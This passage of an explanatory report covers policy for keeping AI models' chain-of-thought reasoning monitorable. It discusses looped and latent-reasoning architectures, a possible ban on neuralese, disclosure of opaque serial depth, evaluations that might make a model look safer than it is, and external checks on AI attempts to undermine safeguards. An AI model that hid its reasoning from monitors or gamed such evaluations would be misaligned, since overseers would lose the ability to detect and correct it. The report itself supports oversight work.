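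Developers have already agreed in principle to favour readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight, developers favour architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. But the recommendation holds only "all else equal", and a company that adopts looping will usually do so because it expects a better or cheaper model.

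IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a think-tank report, describes keeping reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers did it, but each fears losing to a competitor that doesn't. How hard the problem is to solve depends on the "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability. If giving up looping meant spending 10 or 20 per cent more on training, a voluntary agreement might hold. If latent reasoning made models far more capable, governments would probably have to intervene, perhaps through international agreements. *13 Arguments* expresses doubt that companies would accept a large tax for long.

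Any agreement also needs a rule that outsiders can check. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion, considers whether commitments should be based on measured monitorability, architecture or both. A rule based on measured monitorability would let companies use any design that passed the tests, but the tests might make a model look safer than it is. A rule based on architecture is easier to apply before training, but it wouldn't prevent losses of monitorability from other causes, such as the ones OpenAI found in reinforcement learning. One participant favours both, partly because limits on architecture would give interpretability researchers more time.

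Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first report about Astra, asks for disclosure instead of a ban. Companies would do three things:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, and say whether agents share vectors with each other or store them in memory.
- Publish evidence about how monitorable their models are, for example every six months, and let outside experts examine the full results and run their own tests.
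- Publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one was safe, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outsiders could then see a change in architecture before it reached a product, when the company would also lose less by stopping. To protect trade secrets, a company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. If the open model had a depth of 10,000 and the company's model 25,000, the company would report 2.5. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure, but suggest that the greatest depth at which a model could readily perform well would also be informative. Readers could use that second figure to answer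 Greenblatt's question about the dial.

Redwood Research suggests that the outside verifier could rely on interviews with employees, without seeing the architecture, provided that employees could also tell the verifier if a report was wrong. But employees would need to feel free to talk to outsiders, and OpenAI may have made that harder when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Balesni says they had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

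In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of The Information's report and argue that companies shouldn't go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a research manager at OpenAI wrote in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations. So the public disagreement is more about which changes would reduce monitorability and who gets to check than about whether it matters. TNW (2026) makes a similar point about the September dispute, in which people on both sides had signed the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

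Outside checks at OpenAI have since begun on a limited scale. On November 16, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside OpenAI with access to material such as source code and technical documentation when an assessment needs it. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to undermine safeguards. These assessors could probably verify a depth report, but their agreements give them a different task, and OpenAI can ask them to leave confidential information out of their reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

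Other developers have mostly shown their positions through joint statements and research. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed opaque serial depth as a measure, and Google and Anthropic helped found the body that recommends readable architectures. Meta's researchers developed COCONUT, and ByteDance and Nanbeige have released looped models that anyone can download. Daniel Kokotajlo warned Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications. A standard that covered only the largest American companies would not apply to much of this research.
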